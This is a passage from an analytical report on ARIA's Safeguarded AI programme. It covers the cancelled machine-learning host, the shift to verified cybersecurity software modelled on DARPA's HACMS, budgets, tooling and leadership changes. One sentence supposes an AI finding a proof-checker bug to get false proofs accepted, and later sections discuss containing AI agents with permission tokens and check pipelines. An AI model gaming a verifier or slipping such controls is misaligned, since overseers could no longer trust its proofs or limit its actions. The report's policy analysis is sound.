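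In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić and colleagues (2023) extended a similar idea to controllers in an uncertain environment. They trained neural networks to control an agent and, alongside them, a score much like the danger score in the grid example. They divided the task into parts, certified a controller for each, and combined the guarantees. This is very close to what Dalrymple wanted, but the test was to steer an agent through nine simulated rooms. A national grid has vastly more states, and nobody knows its equations as exactly as the researchers knew those of their simulation.

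Hardware is further along, perhaps because a chip's design is already a complete formal model of what the chip should do. In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe and colleagues (2024) used neural networks as certificates for standard circuit designs, and their method outperformed existing academic and commercial tools. Mirco Giacobbe is one of the programme's theory Creators, so ARIA was already paying for some of this expertise, at about £160,000 a project.

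Ammann writes that an explicit proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable", and she hopes that learned certificates will get around this. She intends to move towards physical systems as the tools and models improve. So the progress that was expected to come by default on this objective hadn't happened by May 2026.

General models may have made the target harder to reach. Dalrymple had asked for certified controllers that performed better than uncertified alternatives, and his examples of these alternatives included an ordinary language model working in a loop. If language models improve faster than certified controllers, customers have to give up more performance to get the guarantee, a trade-off Dalrymple hoped to avoid.

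His second step was therefore about half right. Companies developed the proof-writing and programming abilities sooner than he had planned, and a new non-profit would have had trouble keeping up with them. But the companies had not done the work that needs judgement about the physical world, or a guarantee about how a controller behaves in it, which distinguished Safeguarded AI from other work on AI for mathematics.

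### The host and the experiment in governance

The strongest argument against the cancellation is that a better model from a commercial laboratory doesn't provide an independent board or a secure site. This would be true even if general models had acquired all four abilities. Better models may make the board and the site more necessary, because there will be more powerful technology to look after.

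Dalrymple hoped that the organisation would begin a wider international collaboration, and he suggested joint workshops, extended visits and common working groups. By cancelling it, ARIA gave up a chance to find out whether the organisation's board could in practice refuse a waiting customer, or criticise a company that supplied its computing.

ARIA still funds research on how to govern these technologies. In the new thesis, Ammann asks which institutions could keep the technology accountable once people rely on it. But studying such an institution is much easier than running one, and a study won't show whether staff follow a rule when it is inconvenient.

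A defender of the cancellation could answer that the board's decisions would have been a realistic test of governance only if the organisation had technology that others lacked, and ARIA no longer expected that. They could add that £18 million is a lot to spend on a governance experiment whose main scientific purpose has disappeared.

Ammann later gave another reason why the organisation had become less useful. She wrote that a timely international agreement to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. A trusted organisation that could bring rival countries together is less useful if they have no interest in an agreement. But the organisation was partly meant to build trust, so its absence may make an agreement slightly less likely still. Dalrymple didn't mention this reason in November, and it would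 be wrong to assume that it influenced him in September.

The answer is a fairly convincing defence of cancelling the £18m award in its original form, but a much less convincing reason to drop the idea of an independent host altogether.

### What else ARIA could have done

ARIA could instead have finished the competition and awarded the grant if a good team applied. This would have kept the handovers in the tooling area and produced the organisation that ARIA wanted. It would also have committed £18m for two years to a plan that Dalrymple no longer believed in. Much of the first year would have gone on recruitment while commercial models overtook the early research. A firm review after six or nine months could have reduced the risk, but by then the staff would have left their previous jobs and some might have moved country.

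ARIA could also have finished the competition while expecting to choose nobody. The direct burden would have been small, a few weeks for experts to read proposals of up to 50 pages each and an unpleasant wait for the applicants. ARIA would have received several independent measurements of how well existing tools performed on each objective, and forecasts for the following two years, which it needed to test Dalrymple's second step. If the competition stopped before the deadline, ARIA may never have seen most of these figures. It could have asked the Phase 1 teams for just the pages containing them, since it had already paid those teams to think about the question.

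Delaying the organisation's start from January to July 2026 would have left it only 18 months, because the programme has to end in 2027. If hiring everyone took nine months, the full group would have worked together for only nine. The organisation would also have missed the May 2026 date for approving the software teams' requirements. ARIA would have gained six months of evidence about AI progress, but lost a quarter of the project's time and perhaps some of the best applicants.

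A narrower competition was a better option. ARIA could have removed proof search from the objectives and asked for an organisation that specialised in world models and certified controllers. But judging finished proposals against new criteria would have been unfair, so ARIA would have needed a new call. If it had reopened the competition on 1 October and allowed the same 14 weeks for proposals, the deadline would have been 7 January. With the same time for review and contracts, the winner would have signed in late March 2026 and had about 21 months left. This was feasible only if somebody could write a good new call immediately.

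Smaller grants were probably the best alternative. The main objection had been that several groups would find it harder to keep dangerous methods secret. That objection became much weaker once Dalrymple believed that companies would soon develop many of the same methods, and perhaps release them. ARIA could have given six groups £1m each to work on the objectives that companies were neglecting, and still moved £12m to the tooling area. The groups could have started with one field each while they waited for the common modelling language, and ARIA could have stopped funding any of them while keeping the rest.

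ARIA could also have kept a small version of the host. Five people at £15,000 a month each would have cost £1.8m over two years, a tenth of the grant. They could have run commercial models on a secure site for the applications teams, whose industrial partners had confidential data, and put each release of a tool before an independent board. They couldn't have competed with a leading laboratory, but this work wouldn't have required it. The board's powers would have been modest, but ARIA would have learned something about how to run such a board.

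## The move of the applications work to cybersecurity

When ARIA cancelled the machine-learning organisation in 2025, nine applications teams were still finding out what grid operators, drug companies and other customers would want from safeguarded AI. ARIA let them finish that work, but in early 2026 it cancelled their second phase, in which a few teams would have built working products. It then offered £20m for secure software, a field Dalrymple had deliberately left out of the original competition.

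### The products ARIA originally wanted

Dalrymple opened the applications competition in August 2024 to disprove the claim that guaranteed safe AI would be worth no more to customers than ordinary AI. He invited product developers, and also customers such as grid operators, who could take part without building anything. The customers would supply data, explain how they currently did the job and comment on the developers' plans.

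His list of about 20 possible fields went beyond grids and clinical trials to include transport and water treatment. He set seven conditions for a suitable field, most of which made a demonstration easier. Scientists had to understand the field already, so that the difficulty came from "a lot of moving parts" rather than unsolved science. Predictions had to remain useful despite small measurement errors. Customers had to need more reliability than ordinary AI offered and have an existing method for comparison.

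The battery controller from the grid example meets these conditions well. Engineers know the physics, operators already have ways to balance supply and demand, and a test problem can start with one battery and grow to thousands. Weather prediction, also on Dalrymple's list, meets them less well because small errors in today's measurements grow quickly.

The two to four teams that reached the second phase would each have received roughly £2m to £4m to work full-time, first on a proof of concept and then on a product.

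### Medicines, car chargers and business processes

The start-up HASH ran the project on pharmaceutical supply chains, called SAILS. After interviewing more than 80 people in the industry, the team picked out the most promising uses for safeguarded AI, according to ARIA, and is now working with industrial partners to build and test some of them. The interviews are good evidence that the team took its customers seriously, which was the point of the first phase, but they don't show that a drug company would pay extra for a proof. ARIA gives no estimate of the money or time the project could save.

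SAGEflex, an Oxford project by Thomas Morstyn and Jakob Foerster, dealt with the millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries that Britain's grid will have to handle. According to the University of Oxford, small changes in when these devices draw power could free as much energy as several large power plants produce. A central computer could not easily manage all the devices, so the researchers chose multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many pieces of software learn by trial and error to make local decisions that work well together.

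A guarantee about one device is not enough here. If a million car chargers each learn to start when electricity becomes cheap, and each draws 7 kilowatts, demand jumps by 7 gigawatts at once, even though each charger's behaviour is reasonable on its own. The Oxford team therefore set out to produce safety specifications for the devices' combined behaviour, a graded series of test problems, and a software platform on which engineers could compare methods.

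The other Oxford project, led by Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker, was about AI that analyses or runs business processes. They planned to describe a process as a set of steps with probabilities and analyse it with PRISM, a program that calculates how likely a system is to reach a given state. A company could then ask, for example, how often its AI would let a payment through without the required approval.

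All three projects were preparatory. They could establish what a customer needs and how to test a product, but only the second phase could have shown whether a safeguarded product would work better than the customer's existing method.

### Why ARIA dropped the second phase

ARIA gave one reason when it announced the decision, and Nora Ammann added another in the new thesis.

The first is about access to dangerous AI. A company with a dangerous model could earn money from it while keeping the model private, because customers would receive only a certified controller. The demonstrations would show that this was a practical alternative to selling access through a general-purpose chatbot. But AI advanced so fast that ARIA concluded it could no longer assume that high-risk, dual-use models (those that can be used for both good and harm) might stay out of general circulation.

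If attackers can already use such a model directly, a certified grid controller does nothing to stop them. The controller may still work very well, but it can no longer be used instead of releasing the model, because the release has already happened.

ARIA used the word "falsifying" for what had happened to its hypothesis, which is a little too strong. It didn't name a model or explain what counts as openly available. That distinction matters because a company can still restrict a model it sells access to through its own servers, but nobody can withdraw one that people have downloaded. The models available in early 2026 also don't show what companies will do with much more dangerous ones, which Dalrymple most wanted to contain.

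The second reason is that Ammann now thinks a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. A working product in an important industry would have helped to persuade rival countries that the safeguarded route was quick and profitable enough, but with agreement less likely, the demonstrations have far fewer people to persuade.

This reason is weaker than it first appears, because the demonstrations were supposed to make an agreement more likely, so a poor outlook could equally have been a reason to hurry. A poor outlook justifies stopping only if even a very good grid controller would arrive too late or persuade too few people. That is plausible, since the products were not due until the end of 2027, but Ammann doesn't explain what had changed in the international situation.

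Neither reason affects the economic purpose. Keeping the grid in balance still costs billions, and Ammann still lists grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trials as fields that could benefit. However, she now requires an application to have the potential to be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year, a lower threshold than the billions in total that Dalrymple wanted. The second-phase teams would also have had to find their AI elsewhere, a practical difficulty that ARIA's announcement left out.

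Letting the first-phase projects finish was an easy decision, because most of the money was already committed, the work was due to end by March, and an unfinished study of what hospitals need would be of little use.

### Why secure software came next

ARIA based its case for cybersecurity mainly on urgency. It cited Anthropic's reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and that Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it. Anthropic sells these models and benefits if they look impressive, but Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of the 22 as high-severity.

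A defender currently has to close every way into a system, because an attacker needs only one. ARIA argues that this disadvantage comes from how people write software and is not inevitable. A program can respond to network messages in an enormous number of ways, but engineers can describe which responses are acceptable and prove that the program never does anything else, so that an attacker has no unintended behaviour to find.

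ARIA limits this claim to what it calls "pure cyber", which excludes attacks that trick employees, exploit badly configured systems, tamper with a supplier's products or measure physical signals from a chip. These exclusions make the claim almost true by definition, so its practical importance depends on how much damage attackers could still do by other means. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. Attackers who can't break a company's login software may also put more effort into deceiving its staff. ARIA does not account for that shift in its figure of at least a trillion pounds a year for a robust solution.

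Software also gives much quicker feedback than a power grid. Experts can attack a program the week its developers finish it, and others can repeat any attack that succeeds. A grid operator might need months to approve a trial, and the trial would probably not reveal a failure that happens once a decade.

The world model is also easier to build. In 2024 Dalrymple pointed out that verified software suits a simplified gatekeeper, because the specification already contains all the world model needed. For example, published rules define which messages a server should accept under SSH, the standard method of logging in to a remote computer. An engineer can start from those rules to prove an SSH server correct, without having to predict things like how many households will buy solar panels.

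### The precedent of HACMS

ARIA's main precedent is High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by DARPA, the agency on which ministers modelled ARIA. DARPA's own summary, *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems*, gives the goal as building networked vehicles and similar systems that work correctly and have the right safety and security properties. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) is the fullest account. Kathleen Fisher ran HACMS at DARPA and has since become ARIA's chief executive, so ARIA knows the programme unusually well but is unlikely to judge it neutrally.

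The researchers worked on pairs of vehicles, one open to everybody in the programme and one that belonged to a manufacturer. The pair of aircraft consisted of a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two pilots. A "red team" of professional attackers first had six weeks with the unmodified vehicles, with access to their documents and source code, and found serious weaknesses in all of them. The team could crash the quadcopter operator's computer in mid-flight and then take control of the quadcopter.

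Three 18-month phases followed. In the first, the researchers rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a language that rules out common memory errors, producing about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They also proved that the quadcopter would ignore any message that was malformed or came from someone without the right credentials, and would eventually act on any valid message that reached it. The red team spent another six weeks on it, again with all the source code, and failed to break in. The new quadcopter didn't yet have all the functions of the old one, so there was slightly less to attack.

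The second phase was more realistic, because most organisations have old software that they won't replace. The researchers installed seL4, a microkernel whose designers had proved it correct. A microkernel is the small central part of an operating system, which controls everything else. The researchers used seL4 to divide the quadcopter's mission computer into two compartments, one for verified code and one for the unverified camera software. They gave the red team full control of the camera compartment. The attackers destroyed the camera software, once in mid-air, but they couldn't get out of the compartment or disturb the flight. Boeing set up its helicopter similarly, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

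In *Formal Methods at Scale*, Fisher compares this "cyber-retrofit" to strengthening an old building against earthquakes. The US Congress later directed the Department of Defense to study HACMS's methods.

In the third phase, the researchers added a verified monitor that overrides all other software if the vehicle tries to leave a permitted area. Neither a disloyal mechanic who loaded malicious software nor a camera that came with malicious software already on it could send the helicopter outside the area. The monitor is the part of HACMS most like Dalrymple's gatekeeper, but it is far simpler, because it compares a position with a boundary and doesn't have to predict how a national grid will behave.

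A red team that fails to break in may have missed something, which was Dalrymple's original complaint about testing AI. But HACMS had a good comparison, because attackers with the same time and information had succeeded against the old vehicles. However, Fisher and colleagues assumed that the hardware worked and left out attacks by anyone with physical access in the first phase. HACMS is strong evidence that verified software can resist remote attackers, but much weaker evidence that anyone can prove a neural network safe when it controls a physical system. Its main proofs were about software, not about how a helicopter behaves in strong wind.

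### The cost of writing proofs

HACMS worked partly because other people had already spent years verifying seL4. Fisher and colleagues collected figures for several verified programs, and four of them give separate figures for code and proof:

| Program | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Lines of proof per line of code | Person-years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| seL4 microkernel | 10,000 | 480,000 | 48 | 13 |
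| CertiKOS hypervisor | 2,000 | 18,500 | 9 | 1 |
| SHA-256/HMAC cryptography | 407 | 14,400 | 35 | Not given |
| RockSalt browser sandbox | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | Under 2 |

The seL4 team spent two person-years designing and writing the microkernel and 11 proving it correct. With 220 working days in a year, that is about four lines of verified code per person per day. At that rate, a million lines would take 1,100 person-years. ARIA gives a higher figure for seL4, about 27 person-years, perhaps because it includes work on tools that Fisher and colleagues count separately.

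Ammann writes that proof effort has scaled poorly with system size. The table only partly supports her, because the smallest program needed the most proof per line. Fisher and colleagues suggest that seL4 took so much effort to verify because its correct behaviour takes a long time to specify and its parts depend heavily on one another. The kind of program seems to affect proof effort at least as much as its length does.

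ARIA hopes that AI will now do most of the searching for proofs, while a small checker rejects the invalid ones. As evidence, it cites a benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues with 12,504 specifications, for which general-purpose models had to write both a program and a proof. Their success rates in the three programming languages tested were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus/Rust and 27% in Lean. The models were given the specifications, but writing the specification is a large part of the work of verifying a microkernel.

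Verified software can still have bugs in the parts that its proof doesn't cover. One example is CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates other programs into instructions a computer can execute). Researchers who tested C compilers with random programs found 325 bugs, including a few in CompCert. CompCert's bugs were all in its unverified first stage or its description of the hardware, which the proof didn't cover. The researchers found no wrong translations in the verified part, despite using six years of computer time. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, attackers will probably look for bugs in the parts that proofs don't cover.

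### Builders, attackers and eight-week sprints

ARIA opened its cybersecurity competition on 20 May 2026, with a deadline of 1 July. It wanted three to six "blue teams" to build and verify important software, and one red team to attack all of it. No organisation could do both jobs. Blue teams would receive research grants, while the red team would have a service contract with payments tied to the sprints. Applications could be up to five pages long for the blue teams and three for the red team.

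Each sprint lasts eight weeks. A blue team spends six weeks building its software and proving it secure against stated kinds of attack. The red team, which can watch this work throughout, then spends a week trying to break the software and writes a report. In the last week, the blue team studies the report and agrees on its next target with ARIA. Applicants had to describe only the first target in detail, because ARIA expects AI to change what is feasible before the later sprints begin.

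For SSH, a team might first verify how the server reads messages and checks users' credentials. In a later sprint it could add the part that lets several sessions share one connection, and eventually build a complete server that a company could use to replace its current one. Each stage would be useful on its own. ARIA's other suggestions include verifying TLS, which protects most web traffic, and verifying a proof checker itself, since an AI looking for an easy way to succeed might find a bug that makes the checker accept a false proof.

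Teams keep the rights to the software they write but must publish all their specifications and proofs. If a team has taken no steps towards selling or deploying its software within a year of finishing, ARIA may transfer the commercial rights to someone else or require the team to release the software openly. This rule is sensible because verified software, such as a login server, improves security only if people install it.

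The danger of such short sprints is that teams will pick targets they know they can finish. Four people working for six weeks do a little less than half a person-year of work, so to match the proof of seL4 in one sprint, they would have to work about 24 times as fast as its original team. A sensible team will attempt something much smaller, and ARIA's staff will need enough expertise to judge whether its target is too cautious.

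The red team may also have too little time. HACMS gave its attackers six weeks for each assessment, whereas ARIA's have one week in each sprint to attack up to six systems, after watching them being developed. The 65 weeks between the planned start and finish allow about seven sprints and some breaks. With five blue teams, the attackers would have to do about 35 tests. ARIA could use one of the breaks to let them spend several weeks on the most important system, which would be much closer to what HACMS did.

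An early sign of trouble would be specifications that narrow from sprint to sprint while the teams report more and more successful proofs. Another would be red-team attacks that keep succeeding by exploiting assumptions the builders had called harmless. If no operator has agreed to try any of the software by mid-2027, better proofs are unlikely to help.

### Money and awards

ARIA expects to pay each blue team £2.5m to £3.5m and the red team £2m to £3m. The £20m would cover at most five blue teams at the top rate, with a red team at £2.5m. A typical blue team has only two to four people, and ARIA estimates that each team will spend up to £200,000 per sprint on computing for AI. Over seven sprints that comes to as much as £1.4m, which is 40% of the largest blue-team award and 56% of the smallest.

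It is unclear where all the money comes from. ARIA originally planned to spend £24m on the tooling area, and its first awards in machine learning and applications came to £6.4m. Adding the £20m for cybersecurity brings the total to £50.4m, which leaves £8.6m of the programme's £59m. But Ammann writes that ARIA moved the £18m for machine learning to the tooling area. ARIA can fund both this and the cybersecurity work only if it has saved a lot elsewhere, expects to spend less than the full £20m on cybersecurity, or has more than £59m.

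ARIA planned to tell the first applicants the result by 31 July and start work on 1 September. In mid-November it still hadn't named the winners, but promised to announce them "in the coming months". On 4 September it had opened a rolling competition for more blue teams. It didn't ask for another red team, so it had probably found a suitable one. The first rolling cycle closed on 31 October, and applicants were due to hear by 30 November 2026. ARIA expects to make only a few awards this way and may make none in a given cycle.

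In late November, ARIA's *Funding* page still listed the full £20m and three to six teams, so outsiders can't tell how many places remain. Time may run out before the money does, because ARIA now reviews late applications once a quarter, not about once a month as it had planned in May. If a team is told at the end of November that it has been chosen and takes four weeks to sign its contract, it could begin in January 2027 with 11 months and perhaps five sprints left. A team chosen a quarter later would have only about eight months, less than the ten-month minimum ARIA originally planned.

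### Secure software and the control of AI

Critics can fairly object that a programme about controlling powerful AI has become one about secure software. In 2026 ARIA is funding software verification, which Dalrymple said in 2024 did not fit its mission of changing what people believe is possible. He told specialists in the field that the AI community already considered their work possible and valuable, and invited them to get in touch about problems in the physical world instead.

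Ammann replies that HACMS showed only that verified software was possible in principle, and that AI could make it practical on a scale that few people now expect. Most engineers would indeed be surprised if a team of four produced a verified, fast and complete TLS server in a few months. But ARIA also has to show that the work is unlikely to happen without its money. In its cybersecurity call, ARIA mentions growing investment in AI for formal proofs, so the argument used to end the machine-learning organisation could also count against the new projects. ARIA's best answer is probably that companies will build the AI, but may not use it to protect an old water-treatment plant that can't pay much.

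Her broader reply is about societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand what powerful AI makes possible. If attackers will have such AI anyway, and governments won't agree in time to keep it behind gatekeepers, it makes sense to strengthen likely targets. The advantage over Dalrymple's international plan is that this doesn't depend on anyone else's cooperation, since a hospital with a verified login server is safer even if no rival country signs an agreement.

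Some of the suggested software would also help to control AI. One example is a system that gives each AI agent unforgeable tokens for the files, tools and network addresses it may use, so that an agent manipulated by an attacker could use only what it already has permission for. Another would guarantee that everything an AI produces goes through a fixed series of checks before it has any effect. Both resemble Dalrymple's container, but applicants are free to ignore them, and neither predicts the consequences of an AI's actions, which is the gatekeeper's harder task. An agent with permission to control the grid's batteries could still empty them just before the evening peak, and the output could go through every check and still be approved.

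Ammann intends to return to physical systems as the tools improve, and she has raised the possibility of another applications call in 2027. Unless ARIA extends the programme, the winners would have less than a year, which is less time than the first-phase teams had just to study their customers' needs. ARIA could have continued funding one of the nine teams with a second-phase award of £2m to £4m, at most about a fifth of what it set aside for cybersecurity. A single grid or supply-chain product would have tested whether customers value a guarantee about the physical world enough to use it, though it wouldn't have produced an international agreement.

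## How the tooling plan and the leadership changed

ARIA enlarged the tooling area while it moved its applications work to cybersecurity. Ammann wrote in the May 2026 thesis that the £18m meant for the machine-learning organisation had gone to tooling, so that the tools could do more and be ready sooner. By then she had succeeded David Dalrymple as Programme Director, and ARIA had a new chief executive.

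### Where the £18m went

ARIA doesn't seem to have published who received this money. Ammann described the tooling area as fully funded, but the only tooling competitions she linked to were the three original ones, all closed. When she took over, ARIA told the existing tooling Creators that their contracts, funding and objectives would not change. The extra money must therefore be paying for new awards, unless ARIA enlarged some contracts before making that promise.

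The budget already looked too small for both this and the cybersecurity work, and the gap has since grown. ARIA now reports eight cybersecurity projects worth £22m, £2m more than it offered in the call. The table adds this figure and the £18m to the sums ARIA advertised earlier.

| Part of the programme | Original plan | With the announced changes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tooling | £24.0m | £42.0m |
| Machine learning | £19.0m | £1.0m |
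| Applications, first phase | £5.4m | £5.4m |
| Applications, later work | £8.2m | £22.0m |
| Not explained by the calls | £2.4m | none |
| Total | £59.0m | £70.4m |

ARIA still gives the budget as £59m. If that figure is right, and the other awards cost what ARIA advertised, the tooling area can have gained at most about £6.6m. Nobody outside ARIA can tell whether the tooling teams have another £18m to spend.

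### A wider job for the toolkit

Dalrymple originally wanted tools for proving that AI could safely control physical systems, such as the batteries in the grid example. In November 2025 he said he now thought of them as a toolkit for software and hardware verification, systems of many AI agents whose work people can audit, and "more informal knowledge". Ammann added scientific models, such as those of the climate, epidemics and the economy. In an appendix she lists 39 possible uses in seven groups, and 15 of the uses concern software or computer hardware.

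The theorists' task grew less than this list suggests, because Dalrymple had always wanted one language for many kinds of model. Ammann is still relying on category theory to provide it. An electronic circuit, the structure of a computer program and the flow of work through a factory can all be drawn as objects connected according to rules, so a language for combining such diagrams could in principle describe a login server as well as a battery. Ammann doesn't want the language to assume that a system has finitely many states, or even finitely many dimensions. The only restriction she mentions is that the set of states be σ-compact, which roughly means that an endless list of bounded regions can cover it. The number line qualifies, because the stretches from −1 to 1, from −2 to 2 and so on eventually include every number.

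She also wants specifications that compare an AI system with doing nothing. Suppose the chance of a blackout next year is 0.3% if the batteries stand idle. A specification could forbid the controller from raising that chance above 0.31%, which limits the harm the controller adds without counting harm from storms that would have happened anyway. Such a specification is harder to write than a fixed limit, because checking it requires the world model to predict what would happen without the controller.

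A proof may also have to convince people who had no part in making it. Ammann gives the example of a regulator deciding whether to accept a vendor's safety case. The regulator needs to know that the proof applies to the exact system the vendor is selling, but the vendor may not want to reveal how that system works. Ammann suggests building on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone show that a statement is true without disclosing the information behind it, but says these methods need adapting to the scale of the problem.

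### A database for fleets of AI agents

The biggest change is in who will use the tools. Dalrymple had planned for engineers working with AI assistants, and for one AI system in training. Ammann has designed the backend mainly for many AI agents working in parallel and producing proofs several orders of magnitude larger than people have attempted. Dalrymple's backend call already included a proof checker and a store of every version of a model, but software that suits a few dozen engineers may be far too slow for thousands of agents.

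Ammann wants the backend to store models, specifications and proofs as linked objects instead of text files. An agent could then retrieve every part of the grid model that depends on a battery's charging rate without reading the rest. The backend should also record failed attempts and check what changes mean when it merges them. For example, one agent might raise the batteries' maximum charging rate while another lowers the limit on the transformer that supplies them. Ordinary version control compares lines of text, so it would accept both changes if they were in different files. Ammann's backend should reject the combination and identify the limit it breaks.

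Nobody should be able to save a claim as a theorem until the checker has accepted a proof of it. Every stored theorem would then be true if the checker and its basic assumptions are sound. This makes the speed of checking important. If 1,000 agents each submit a proof once a minute and each check takes one second, a single checker can handle only 60 proofs a minute, so it would take 17 checkers working in parallel to keep up. Ammann also wants each agent to work on its own copy of the data and exchange changes with the others later, so that slow connections don't hold it up.

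Separate copies make the guarantee harder to keep. One agent may prove that the transformer never overheats while another changes the charging rate in a different copy, and the proof may not hold for the merged model. Ammann writes that adding new facts shouldn't force the backend to recheck everything. That's reasonable, but agents will also change existing facts, and the backend will have to work out exactly which proofs each change affects. She says database designers, programmers and logicians have solved many of the separate problems over several decades. She is betting that someone can now combine their solutions, though this kind of work is often the hardest part of a software project.

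### What is left for people to check

If agents produce the proofs, people are left to audit the specifications and assumptions. Ammann wants the interface designers to help people state what they want, look at unusual cases and see why an agent made a particular choice. She hopes a small team could then supervise a much larger fleet of agents.

Whether a small team is enough depends on how much it has to read. If a fleet finished 1,000 verified components a week and an engineer needed two hours to audit each specification, the audits would take 2,000 hours a week, or 50 full-time engineers. The team can avoid this by auditing only the specification of the whole system and using the checker to confirm that the components' specifications together imply it. For a server, the engineers would then read a short statement about who may log in instead of a thousand statements about its internal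 parts. This works best when the overall requirement is short. A national grid also needs a long list of physical assumptions, and somebody has to audit them all. Ammann doesn't estimate how many people a fleet would need.

Ammann concedes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), an open letter inviting applications for the cybersecurity funding, that getting specifications right for a real system "remains genuinely hard". The AI that helps with this work could also introduce mistakes. A proof checker will reject an agent's false proof, but it will accept a correct proof of a bad specification that the agent suggested and a tired engineer approved. Ammann makes a related point among her thesis's open questions, saying that how much AI can help people still depends on how reliable and well aligned it is.

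### The jobs nobody had been given

The cancelled organisation was supposed to approve the backend and interface teams' requirements, supply the AI and eventually maintain the code. Of these jobs, only supplying the AI has a clear replacement.

ARIA hasn't said who approves the requirements. Ammann calls her list for the backend "our current thinking", so she has probably taken over much of the job herself, which would be within a Programme Director's authority. Dei Vilkinsons, the chief executive of HASH, wrote on 18 May 2026 that his company leads the work on interfaces for the whole programme, and that Ammann's requirements for the toolkit closely match software HASH has been building for years. That could save a lot of time. But HASH leads one part of the tooling area and sells its own platform, so it shouldn't be the only judge of what the programme needs. ARIA could easily ask some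 of the cybersecurity teams to approve the requirements as well.

Commercial laboratories now supply the AI. In her letter Ammann told cybersecurity applicants to "take whatever AI and tooling you can get your hands on", and ARIA expects them to include the cost of computing in their budgets. This gives the teams much better models than a new non-profit could have trained, and they can change supplier when a better one appears. But they depend on companies that can raise prices, withdraw a model or restrict its use. ARIA no longer funds a dedicated machine-learning effort for world-modelling, although Vilkinsons thinks the question still matters and says that HASH is continuing to invest in it.

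Nobody has publicly agreed to maintain the code. Under the original timetable, the machine-learning organisation would have taken it over in August or September 2027. Ammann now says the programme is "still trying to figure out" maintenance, documentation, standards and governance. This is a serious gap, because she also expects the most important uses of the toolkit to come after the programme ends. A company that builds a water-treatment controller with the tools in 2029 would need someone to fix any bug in the proof checker. HASH and Topos, the non-profit that makes the modelling software CatColab, could maintain their own programs, but ARIA would still have to find someone to keep all the parts working together.

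### Progress against the original dates

ARIA was due to review the backend and interface teams in about June 2026 and decide whether each should continue. It doesn't seem to have published the results. A few weeks before the review was due, HASH published a post describing itself as leading the interface work, so the post isn't evidence that HASH passed.

The theory teams were due to hand over the full specification of the modelling language in September. In June ARIA still described a single "dissertation-length" definition as the intended output. Ammann promised a "reference definition" in her thesis, with rules for combining models and a library of results about what can be combined, but she gave no date. In late November ARIA's programme page did not mention a finished specification. The backend teams may have a good draft that nobody else has seen. If they don't, they will have less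 time than they planned, which was about a year between receiving the specification and finishing the software. If the specification arrived at the end of December, they would have eight or nine months.

HASH has released hgres, a database engine that records when each piece of information was true and where it came from, and a preview of HashQL, a language for querying such data. It also makes Petrinaut, an editor for Petri nets, which are diagrams of processes in which several things happen at once. HASH says Petrinaut is contributing to the programme's toolkit. Vilkinsons doesn't mention a proof checker among the releases. Much of this software comes from work that HASH was doing anyway, so it doesn't show how much ARIA's money has achieved.

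In April 2026 Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead a theory project, released a paper on combining Lyapunov functions, the scores that prove a system stable. They use assume-guarantee reasoning, in which an engineer proves that each part behaves well as long as its neighbours do, and then checks that the parts meet one another's assumptions. This is close to what Dalrymple wanted in 2024, which was for engineers to be able to update one type of battery without redoing the proof for the entire grid. The paper is an encouraging sign that some of the mathematics fits together, but it is still far from a language that programmers can implement.

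### A new director and a new chief executive

Dalrymple, Ammann and the chief executive, Ilan Gur, were among those who made or approved the decision to cancel the machine-learning organisation. By the end of April 2026 Gur had left and the other two had changed jobs.

Gur was the first to leave, and by late November 2025 ARIA had announced that Kathleen Fisher would succeed him in February. ARIA chose her from 314 applicants. She had led DARPA's Information Innovation Office, with a portfolio of $500m and more than 50 programmes. ARIA said it had planned from the start for leaders to serve limited terms. In his farewell note of 30 January, *Stay bold, ARIA*, Gur (2026) wrote that he had reached the end of his term. Neither ARIA nor Gur mentioned Safeguarded AI as a reason for his departure.

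Dalrymple already favoured a verified firewall as the next demonstration in November 2025, more than two months before Fisher started. The dates therefore don't strongly support crediting her with the move to verified software, even though she had run HACMS. But Dalrymple knew by then that she was coming, and he cited HACMS himself. ARIA published the new thesis and the cybersecurity call after she arrived, so she was at least in charge when the plan became official.

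Dalrymple handed over to Ammann in early 2026 and became Technical Advisor. ARIA said that he had "decided to transition" after launching the programme and establishing its technical foundations, but gave no personal reason. On 30 April, ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presented the handover as an example of its general policy that Programme Directors normally serve three years, with the possibility of two more. Dalrymple had served almost three. ARIA argues that a deadline makes directors decisive and more willing to stop projects that aren't working.

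A three-year term is too short for a programme like this one. Dalrymple spent roughly the first year defining his field and writing the thesis, and the programme was to last about three and a half years. ARIA therefore needed either to extend his appointment or to find a successor, and it should have planned for a successor from the beginning.

ARIA also claims that progress doesn't depend on continuity. Safeguarded AI is a poor test of this claim, because the handover preserved much of that continuity. Ammann had worked on the programme since before it began, ARIA said that she had "effectively been running" it alongside Dalrymple, and Dalrymple stayed on to advise her. The Creators kept their contracts and still dealt with someone who already knew them. ARIA also promised to turn the tools into open, usable infrastructure and to hire a new Technical Specialist. By October ARIA listed Agustín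 Martínez Suñé, a researcher in formal verification and machine learning, as Science + Technology Lead. This is probably Ammann's old job under a new title, since ARIA had by then used the same title for her earlier role.

Yoshua Bengio joined as Scientific Director in 2024, but ARIA doesn't seem to have said whether he still has the role. Its web page didn't list him in the programme team in October or November 2026. This may mean very little, because the November version also left out Ammann, and ARIA had announced no change of director there.

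ARIA's founding chair, Matt Clifford, has since left as well. He stepped down on 7 September after an MP raised a possible conflict of interest over his new job at Anthropic, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). He said he didn't want the job to distract from ARIA's work. The chair doesn't direct Safeguarded AI, so his departure probably had little immediate effect on the programme.

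### The new thesis as a plan

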